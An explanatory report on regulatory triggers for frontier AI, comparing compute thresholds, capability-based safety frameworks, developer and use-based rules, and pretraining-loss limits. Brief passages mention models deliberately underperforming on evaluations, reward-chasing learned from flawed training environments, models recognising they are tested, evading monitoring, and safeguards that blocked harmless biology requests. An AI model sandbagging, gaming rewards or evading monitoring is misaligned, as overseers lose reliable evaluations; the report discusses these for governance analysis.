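The most important and most disputed feature of training compute is that it tracks risk. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, which measures the error in its predictions. Models with lower loss tend to be better at practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and people rely on them more, so their failures have worse consequences. The evidence for the link between compute and loss is good. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models that shows a clear trend towards lower loss in larger training runs.

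The links from loss to capability and from capability to risk are weaker. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions could do almost no arithmetic until the ability appeared abruptly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Erben and colleagues write that compute helps predict average performance across many tasks but is unreliable for any single task. This is a serious weakness for laws concerned with particular abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

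Compute is also easy to quantify because it is a single number, whereas capability has many dimensions and benchmarks soon go out of date. However, as the example model shows, people can agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about what to include. Heim and Koessler considered the exact method unimportant because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so a developer close to the threshold one year would be well past it the next. That is true of companies competing to build the largest models, but less so of a company that keeps building models of the same size.

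A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, when there is still time to protect the model from theft. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that they will pass a threshold.

In principle, outsiders can also check compute without learning trade secrets. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer used and for how long, without seeing the training data or the model's design. Erben and colleagues suggest further measures, such as investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute and protecting employees who report violations. But they find it unclear whether the AI Act authorizes regulators to obtain cloud companies' records, and doubt that comprehensive verification is feasible without new laws or international agreements.

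According to Heim and Koessler, a developer that avoids a compute threshold by training with less compute generally gets a less capable model, which is usually also less risky. A developer might, however, be able to lower its model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less useful. Better training methods can reach the same capability with less compute, but Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress, not evasion.

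Finally, a compute threshold applies to few developers because computing power is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. These figures assume a low rental price for chips and leave out staff and earlier experiments, so the full cost of developing such a model would be higher. Most start-ups and university groups could not afford to develop one.

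### Compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler would limit the role of compute mainly to selecting models for scrutiny, with test results then determining which safeguards those models need. Because some of the selected models will be harmless, the duties that compute triggers should impose little burden and be easy to reverse. Notifying a regulator and testing for dangerous capabilities meet this condition. Compute can also trigger precautions such as stronger security, provided that the developer may drop them if tests show they are unnecessary.

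Regulators in other fields also use numerical thresholds to decide when a closer assessment is needed. In its ecological assessments, the US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a fuller study only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Heim and Koessler thought the AI Act mostly fitted this approach. Their main reservation was that its duties to mitigate risks and secure the model could be read as making compute alone determine the safeguards. They hoped the Act's codes of practice would tie specific measures to test results. The right to contest the presumption also helps, because a provider that succeeds is released from the extra duties, although it must comply until the Commission agrees.

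They also argued that most AI rules should not depend on compute. Whether a hiring system discriminates depends largely on how an employer uses it, and a small model can infringe copyright as easily as a large one.

### Sparing small developers

Critics of SB 1047 had objected that a compute threshold could capture routine development. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published by the newsletter Transformer in October 2024, a month after the bill was vetoed, replied that thresholds protect smaller companies. It argued that someone has to decide which models to test. Without a compute threshold, every developer would have to pay for expensive tests to find out whether its model was dangerous, and only the largest companies could easily afford them. A threshold set just above the highest training compute of any existing model would limit the tests to a few companies such as OpenAI,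 Anthropic and Google, and regulators could raise it again if the next generation proved harmless.

This argument assumes that dangerous abilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute. The essay does not address what to do when smaller models later acquire the same abilities, and a threshold that keeps rising would not cover those models.

California's legislature gave a similar reason for its own law in 2025. Its findings in AGORA call for tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The same year, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26, partly so that the regulator could concentrate its limited evaluation staff on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

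Illinois also adopted the high training-compute threshold in 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI, one of the companies the laws target, endorsed the states' common approach as the basis for a de facto national standard. But the number of models above the threshold is likely to grow. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

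The benefit of a high threshold to a small developer also depends on the duty. Testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons takes specialists and money, while telling a regulator about an upcoming training run takes very little. Heim and Koessler argue that stricter requirements should, other things being equal, have higher thresholds. By that reasoning, a duty to notify could start at a much lower threshold than a duty to pay for a yearly audit. The three states instead start all their duties for developers at 10^26.

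## The case for evaluated capability

Heim and Koessler proposed choosing safeguards based on test results. A capability trigger also uses test results to decide whether the obligation applies at all, whatever the model cost to train. The leading AI companies have based their safety frameworks on such triggers, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to build on them.

### From a threat to a release decision

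Developers start with a harm and work back to the model. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* begins with catastrophic outcomes and then sets out threat scenarios, chains of events that could lead to them. An outcome must meet four criteria. It must be plausible enough for testers to simulate a path to it, its harm must be catastrophic, and its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about in the same way, for example at the same cost, with existing tools and no general-purpose AI. In one scenario, a small group with low or moderate skills learns enough science to complete complex chemical or biological work.

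The developer then works out which capabilities a model would need for the scenario to happen. For the small group, Meta's examples include PhD-level proficiency in the relevant speciality and the ability to explain technical material to people without training. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm by a given path. This level is the trigger's threshold. Unlike 10^25 FLOP, it is described in words, so someone has to judge whether a model's test scores show that it has been reached.

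Models improve between full assessments, so Google also sets an earlier "alert threshold" to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google analyses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan will usually include safeguards, but if the model is far from the critical level, Google may adjust the alert threshold instead. Meta also uses ordinary skills as early signals. For example, once a model can code to a certain standard, Meta typically tests it for cybersecurity risks.

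The tests range from automatically marked questions to red teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help out of the model, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Results depend heavily on how well testers elicit the model's abilities. A model that fails at its first attempt may succeed if it can use software tools, reason in steps or try several times. Google therefore aims to give models suitable tools and extra computing power during tests. Meta typically tests a version without safety measures, since refusals could hide what the model can do. Good elicitation takes practice. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason in steps or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of serious underestimation was low. A model may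 also underperform on purpose, which ordinary prompting will not correct.

Developers interpret a model's score by comparing it with what human experts achieve, with earlier models, and with what an attacker could do without AI. They then choose two kinds of safeguards. Security measures stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights (its parameters). Deployment measures, such as refusal training, monitoring and identity checks, make it harder for customers to misuse the model. Both are necessary because someone who steals the weights can remove the refusals.

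The final step is deciding whether to release the model. Google tests the safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and, for a model at a critical level, adds a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must approve the model before it goes to outside users. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides. In both companies, the people who judge whether the model is safe enough work for the company that wants to release it.

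### Four frameworks and their biological thresholds

The four best-known frameworks all have thresholds for biological weapons, which are worded similarly but differ in substance. Google has critical levels and, below them, a new class of "tracked" levels for significant but less severe harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, rewritten in April 2025, has High and Critical levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July as version 3.4, has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. Meta also uses High and Critical, but defines them by what the model contributes to a scenario and whether safeguards can contain it.

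| Company | A biological threshold, in its own words | The other level | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", with added harm at severe scale | Tracked level: the same actors, with significant but not severe harm | Assessment of remaining risk before release; at the critical level, also a safety case and stronger security |
| OpenAI | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known threats (High) | Critical: helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help | High: safeguards before release; Critical: safeguards during development too |
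| Anthropic | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Replaces scarce experts in developing novel weapons | Filters on conversations, controlled access and security; at the higher level, the same over more uses |
| Meta | "Proliferation of known medium-impact biological or chemical weapons" to less skilled actors | Separate outcomes for high-impact and novel weapons | High: release only with tested safeguards; Critical: limits on further development too |

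Google classifies attackers by their resources, while Anthropic and OpenAI classify them by their training. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic technical background. A model that mainly helped rich amateurs could therefore be rated differently by Google than by the other two companies. Google's two levels involve the same attackers but differ in the scale of the harm. Anthropic's and OpenAI's higher levels concern new weapons and more expert users, so a model could become far better at helping novices without getting any closer to those levels.

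The companies also measure help against different baselines. Google compares the model with a world without generative AI, and OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, the measured help from any one model would shrink as competitors released similar ones. Google does, however, consider competitors' models when deciding whether to release its own. If another company's public model is as capable and less well protected, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk, which lightens the duty attached to the threshold without moving the threshold itself.

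Anthropic's duties have also become less firm. Until February 2026, its policy committed it to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. For novel weapons, the company plans to extend its existing protections to more uses, while its stricter recommendation for the industry would probably mean security at about level 4 on the five-level scale of the research institute RAND. Crossing one threshold can therefore lead to two sets of safeguards, and Anthropic has firmly promised only the weaker set.

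### Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds are CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. Two releases in the autumn of 2026 show how it applies them.

The CB-2 threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes that wants to develop a weapon with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Such a team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can do the specialist's work, from designing the agent to spreading it.

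Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the tests before release, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The summary supports the CB-2 decision mostly by comparing the model with an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the biological tests, and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2.

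A decision based on comparing a model with its predecessor is only as good as the decisions before it. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, described the CB-2 decision as much less clear than for previous models. The company thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers. Comparing each model with the last is a sensible way to save effort, but modest differences between successive models can add up to a large one.

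Opus 5.5 was released with the expanded biological safeguards that Anthropic already used for Claude Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August because they were stopping too many harmless requests. It still barred work such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons. Anthropic had therefore corrected an overly broad safeguard within about two months, without changing the threshold.

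Outside evaluators also tested Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). One was METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR (2026) had access for ten business days and used five tasks to examine whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. Its findings were consistent with Anthropic's own, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR did not examine biological weapons or set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

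The biological evidence for Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, included work by human teams. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes the results. Participants used the model on one of two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare-earth elements, and graders scored their reports. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario.

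These figures show a large time saving, but they are estimates and opinions, not a comparison with a group that worked unaided. The evidence that the model had not crossed CB-2 was about quality. No report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis but a poor judge of novelty and of which technical details mattered. A team relying on it would still need someone with the specialist's judgement, so it had not crossed CB-2.

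Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but doubted that the method would catch a sudden change in ability in advance. He also complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed the decision. That complaint is fair. A score of 3 out of 10 is reassuring, but a reader cannot tell whether a 5 would have triggered the next set of safeguards or another discussion.

After this decision, the safeguards differed by user. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

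A numerical threshold still requires judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if, among other things, AI progress runs at double the rate expected without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause. Mowshowitz objected to the decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it, because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. But Anthropic's threshold applies to progress in what AI models can do, which, according to the policy, doesn't necessarily double when researchers' productivity does. The two sides could therefore accept the same measurement and still disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed.

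### Capability in European and American law

The EU AI Act already targets capability, and uses compute to presume that a model has "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these relative to the most advanced models, whereas company thresholds describe a particular danger. A model can match the best in the world at translation and coding but be no use to someone making a weapon, and a model well behind the best may still be dangerous.

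The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, brings European law closer to the company approach. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, although Meta declined to when it appeared. Signatories with systemic-risk models must set risk tiers for at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, though they may also include other measures. The model must not yet have reached at least one of the tiers, so developers have to describe the next level of risk in advance, much as Anthropic defined CB-2 before any of its models met it.

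The code lets developers decide what their tiers contain, and California's SB 53 likewise lets large developers set the capability thresholds in their published frameworks. The developer must review its assessments before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company. In its scaling policy, Anthropic uses the statute's phrase "catastrophic risk" for something more extreme, such as threats to human existence, and it covers the statutory meaning in a separate compliance framework. A Californian regulator checking whether the company has kept its legal promises therefore has to read the compliance framework rather than the scaling policy, which sets out CB-1 and CB-2.

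Some American legislators want capability to trigger a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would prohibit superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. In November, the magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the bill would prohibit existing systems.

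Supporters could answer that a precursor is supposed to appear early, and that a ban that waited for superintelligence would come too late. Alert thresholds follow the same reasoning, but they trigger a lighter duty. If Google sets an alert too low, it has to do some extra analysis and can then move the alert, but if Congress defines a precursor too broadly, it outlaws products that many people use, and only Congress can correct the mistake. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. That would affect fewer systems, but legislators would still have to decide how much of the work an AI must do before the ban applies, and the dispute over Mythos 5.2 suggests that experts would disagree.

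### Why supporters want to test for danger directly

Supporters mainly argue that a rule about dangerous abilities should depend on whether a model has them. Testing for capability avoids most of the uncertain steps between computation and harm. If legislators worry that a novice could use a model to make a known pathogen, testers can study how much the model helps novices with that kind of work. The test is still a proxy, because testers won't let novices make an actual weapon, but it is a much closer proxy than the number of operations in a training run.

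Direct testing also lets a regulator match obligations to specific dangers. Google recommends different levels of security for different critical capabilities. For biological weapons it recommends level 2+, its own addition to the RAND scale, because the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated theft. For a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, it recommends level 4, even though such security might slow innovation considerably. Training compute is a single number for each model, so it cannot distinguish a model that is dangerous in biology from one that is dangerous in AI research. Opus 5.5 had reached Anthropic's threshold for known weapons but was far from the one for automated research, and its safeguards could reflect both results.

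A capability trigger can also exempt harmless models regardless of their training compute, which SB 53's fixed compute threshold cannot do. Google considers a model that reaches none of its capability levels acceptable for further development and release, and Meta considers a model at "moderate or lower" risk safe for broad release without specific safeguards against the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified. Google may also check models below the frontier for new capabilities, which would help it notice a dangerous ability that appeared after little training.

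Testers often cannot clearly establish what a model can do, which weakens the argument. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research at the time, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Some of its tests had also become too easy to reveal differences between successive models.

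Supporters reply that a developer in doubt can apply the safeguards anyway. Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on the threshold decision alone. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive proof that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. This answer is less persuasive when the safeguards are a heavy burden, because the company that bears the burden also decides how much doubt is enough to apply them. Anthropic's caution also affects researchers who are blocked from using Fable for virology work.

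Anthropic itself doesn't think companies should keep this role permanently. Its policy recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must produce risk analyses and whether their arguments are adequate, while sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. Those bodies would still need a way to choose developers before anyone has tested their models, and the obvious candidate is a simple filter based on compute, as Heim and Koessler recommended.

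### Waiting until the model exists

Capability can be tested only after training, which is early enough for many duties. Critics object that by then the developer has spent the money and the dangerous model already exists. But a novice cannot use a model that nobody has released or stolen, so if the test is done before release, the developer still has time to add refusal training or filters, or to keep the model private.

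Developers can also get partial answers earlier. Google applies its risk process to various checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of development. Meta forecasts a new model's abilities from a "reference class" of comparable models, its own and other companies', which it also tests. If the new model exceeds expectations during development, Meta treats this as a reason for further tests. Meta's Critical level can apply before training ends, and development may then continue only if the company judges the catastrophic risks acceptable.

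Forecasts of this kind have a mixed record. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before a model trained at up to six times the scale became dangerous. In 2024 the company admitted that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It thought the risk was small as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale. Forecasts from earlier models are most likely to fail when abilities jump suddenly, which is also when a warning would be most valuable.

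Some capabilities are also hard to establish before people use the model. A model meets Google's threshold for accelerating AI research when it "has been used" to speed up progress substantially, so the evidence comes from Google's own laboratories after the work has begun. Google justifies this by pointing out that outsiders are unlikely to put more effort into such research than it does. But this danger doesn't depend on public release, and by the time Google can confirm that a model has crossed the threshold, its researchers may already have used it to build the next one.

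Theft raises a similar problem. The weights of a dangerous model are worth stealing as soon as they exist, and a company cannot set up background checks, insider-threat teams and round-the-clock monitoring in the days between a worrying test result and a release. It has to begin that work earlier, based on a forecast or something it knows before training, such as the size of the planned run.

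## The case for other triggers: the developer, the use, or several tests together

Background checks and insider-threat teams protect everything a company is working on, so tying them to a single model makes little sense. For such duties, the company may be the better trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Other critics of novelty, compute and capability as triggers would base obligations on how people use a system, on a different measurement, or on several conditions together.

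### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a frontier AI law should apply to a company once its yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute, passes a set amount. They count only five to ten American firms building frontier systems, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to do so. American law already regulates insurers and financial firms as companies, in industries where risky products change quickly.

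They object to compute thresholds mainly because training is only one source of a model's ability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. It does better on many tasks when it has more time to think, which takes more inference compute, the computation used to run a model. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. A company pays for research, training and inference, so its total spending depends less than training compute does on which of them produces the next advance.

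A developer trigger also removes the need to decide whether a model is covered because of how it was designed. Suppose a model above the compute threshold discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a successor below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the successor should count because a covered model helped to create it, and whether the answer changes if human researchers did much of the work. Two states with identical thresholds could answer differently.

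But spending needs a definition too. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to write one for a related purpose, limiting the compute that companies use to improve their models. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They preferred to leave out some safety and product work so that companies could spend more on safety, but this gives companies a reason to relabel research. They would therefore count an activity when it is unclear whether it belongs. A spending trigger could do the same, though it would then cover a few companies that do little frontier research.

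Obligations could also come from compulsory membership of a self-regulatory organisation. Lawfare describes one for AI whose rules would have the force of law for all frontier developers, though someone would still have to decide which companies those are. The idea is under consideration in the US executive branch.

### California's revenue test

SB 53 uses a simpler measure of the developer, its revenue. A company above the compute threshold has further duties as a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

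| Subject | Every frontier developer | Also required above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Publish a report on intended uses, restrictions and other basic facts | Summarise the assessment of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Serious incidents | Tell the state within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Nothing further |
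| Use inside the company | No duty | Send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk, by default every three months |
| Public statements | Say nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | The same for compliance with the framework |
| Employees | Do not punish covered staff who report serious dangers | Provide an anonymous channel, with monthly updates to the person reporting |
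| Civil penalty | None under the law's main penalty clause | Up to $1 million for each violation |

Because of the last row, the revenue test matters more than the list of duties suggests. A smaller developer must report a serious incident, but the clause that sets fines for failing to report one covers only large developers.

Revenue is easy to verify because companies already keep accounts, and a developer knows on 1 January which tier it is in for the year. Revenue also gives a rough idea of who can afford a compliance team. It is a weaker guide to what a company is building. A start-up can spend a billion dollars on training before it has any customers and stay in the lower tier, though Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it. Revenue from any business counts, so a supermarket chain that trained one model above 10^26 operations would be in the upper tier from the start.

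A revenue test also does not correct the compute threshold, because it applies only to developers that have already passed that threshold. This limitation became more important in December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 operations.

### Small firms with dangerous models

The obvious objection to a developer trigger is that a small firm can build a dangerous model. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) gives this objection some support. Magic, an AI company with far fewer chips than the largest laboratories, matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $0.5 million. It then used ten times as much compute, for about $4 million, to train a model that predicted text better than any publicly available base model.

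These results are for raw models, before the training that makes them useful assistants, and do not measure help with weapons or cyberattacks. The price of a training run also excludes the research that made it cheap. Magic says its gains compounded over time, and a test based on yearly research spending would count the salaries and experiments behind them. But a second firm that learned the same methods could avoid most of that expense and fall below the thresholds for both research spending and training compute.

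Defenders of a developer trigger can reply that it serves a different purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law mainly to help governments and the public learn about new risks before and as they emerge. They think nobody can yet define the dangerous properties well enough to write them into a trigger. Regulators who want to learn about new risks can sensibly focus on the companies that spend the most on research, and missing a small firm does limited damage if a larger one has already reported the same danger.

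The reply works for duties to disclose and report, but it is much weaker for duties to contain a danger, because a small firm's unsecured model can do harm even if every large company has secured its own. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim that developer triggers should be the only triggers. A law that exempts small firms from audits could still require any firm that discovers a dangerous capability to report it and secure the model.

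### Regulating the use

Many harms depend more on how a system is used than on who built it. The EU AI Act therefore has a separate list of high-risk uses, which involves no compute threshold or novelty test. The list includes software that ranks job applicants, marks students' work, scores creditworthiness, decides who gets public benefits or helps to assess asylum claims. Providers of such systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Organisations that use the systems have lighter duties, such as assigning competent staff to supervise them.

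The duties for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

A system with a listed purpose is exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. A provider relying on this exception must document its reasoning. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, so a program that converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but one that predicts which applicants will perform well would not.

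California's privacy regulations, which took effect on 1 January 2026, apply a similar idea to risk assessments. A business must do one before it:

- sells personal information or shares it for targeted advertising
- processes sensitive personal information, with some exceptions for routine staff administration
- uses automated technology to make a significant decision about someone's finances, housing, education, work or health care
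- infers traits such as ability or reliability by systematically observing job applicants, students or workers, or from people's presence in a sensitive location
- processes personal information to train certain systems, including those for significant decisions and facial recognition

The age of the technology is irrelevant. A lender that has approved loans automatically with the same scoring program for ten years must assess it by the end of 2027. The small accountancy firm with the minute-taking software had to do an assessment under the British list because the software was new, but in California it would probably need none unless it used the recordings to judge its staff. The firm might also be too small for the state's privacy law, which generally covers businesses with yearly revenue above about $26.6 million or personal information on at least 100,000 people or households.

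A list of uses gives businesses clear notice and still applies once a technology is no longer new. But whoever writes the list has to anticipate the uses that matter. The European list includes systems for emergency patient triage but not the drafting of clinical notes, so a hospital's AI note-taker would be high-risk only if it qualified under the law on medical devices. The regulators who wrote Europe's newness criterion were worried about such unlisted cases.

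Ball and Ramakrishnan instead object that use-based rules can burden AI development as much as model-based ones. Businesses that adopt AI bear the compliance costs first, and they vastly outnumber frontier developers. If those costs discourage them from buying AI, developers lose customers. A rule about hiring or lending also cannot address the theft of a model that nobody has yet deployed. Use is therefore a good trigger for duties about discrimination but a poor one for duties about laboratory security.

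### A limit on pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model predicts text it has not seen. This measurement lies between training compute and tested capability.

Suppose the next word in a test passage is "bank", and the model gave it a probability of one in four. Its loss on that word is −ln(1/4), or about 1.39. The model's loss is the average over all the words in the test, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of that average. If the model gave every word in the test a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity.

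Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. This duty to stop is far heavier than a duty to publish a report. The timing of his proposal reflected OpenAI's own figures for 13 models, tested on a fixed set of data from its codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

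机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article, gives the fullest account of the argument that followed and lists four advantages Pachocki saw in loss. Loss summarises broad ability in one number, and it does not reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks, on which the best models soon score close to 100%. It can warn of abilities that nobody has tested for, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning, during which some of the risk may arise. Unlike compute, loss also reflects better methods, so a developer that trained a stronger model with fewer operations would still reach the limit.

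Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength, and published Anthropic's own figures. But he found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

First, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

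| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's figures show the same pattern, since three versions of Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored from 130 to 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to show the least a model can do but not the most. Mowshowitz had noticed much the same thing in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026). OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress came from later training.

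Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer could easily make its model's loss look worse without weakening the finished product, for example by changing how training ends or adding other goals to word prediction. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, but to lower a general capability score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover expect subtler ones, and cases where experts honestly disagree about what counts as cheating.

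The third drawback is a safety risk: if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, and a flaw in one can teach the model to chase scores or otherwise misbehave. Kaplan also compared four recent Claude models in an automated audit of misbehaviour, where a lower score is better. The score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the weakest model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the strongest. Kaplan acknowledged that this evidence is thin. It covers four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. Stronger pretraining also carries a risk, because it lets models do more work without writing down reasoning that people can monitor.

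The first drawback seems the most damaging to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki also proposed "other measurements" and himself named advances outside pretraining as a problem. Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticisms and still support a limit, because slowing one source of progress is better than slowing none. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit held, and then advance very quickly once someone lifted or broke it. They also want a competent third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify.

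Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measurements: general capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. External evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models. He would combine this with a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for research into more capable AI. That duty would begin on a known date, so no one would have to interpret a score to trigger it.

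### Combining tests

Whoever writes a rule with several measurements must decide how to combine them. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues sorts thresholds by what they measure: the developer (such as its headcount), the cost of building the model (including compute), the model itself (such as its test results), and the model's effects (such as its number of commercial users). The report advises legislators to choose among them according to the purpose of the duty, and it is sceptical of generic developer measures for AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test partly avoids this criticism because it measures AI spending, which is a better indicator of what a company is building than headcount.

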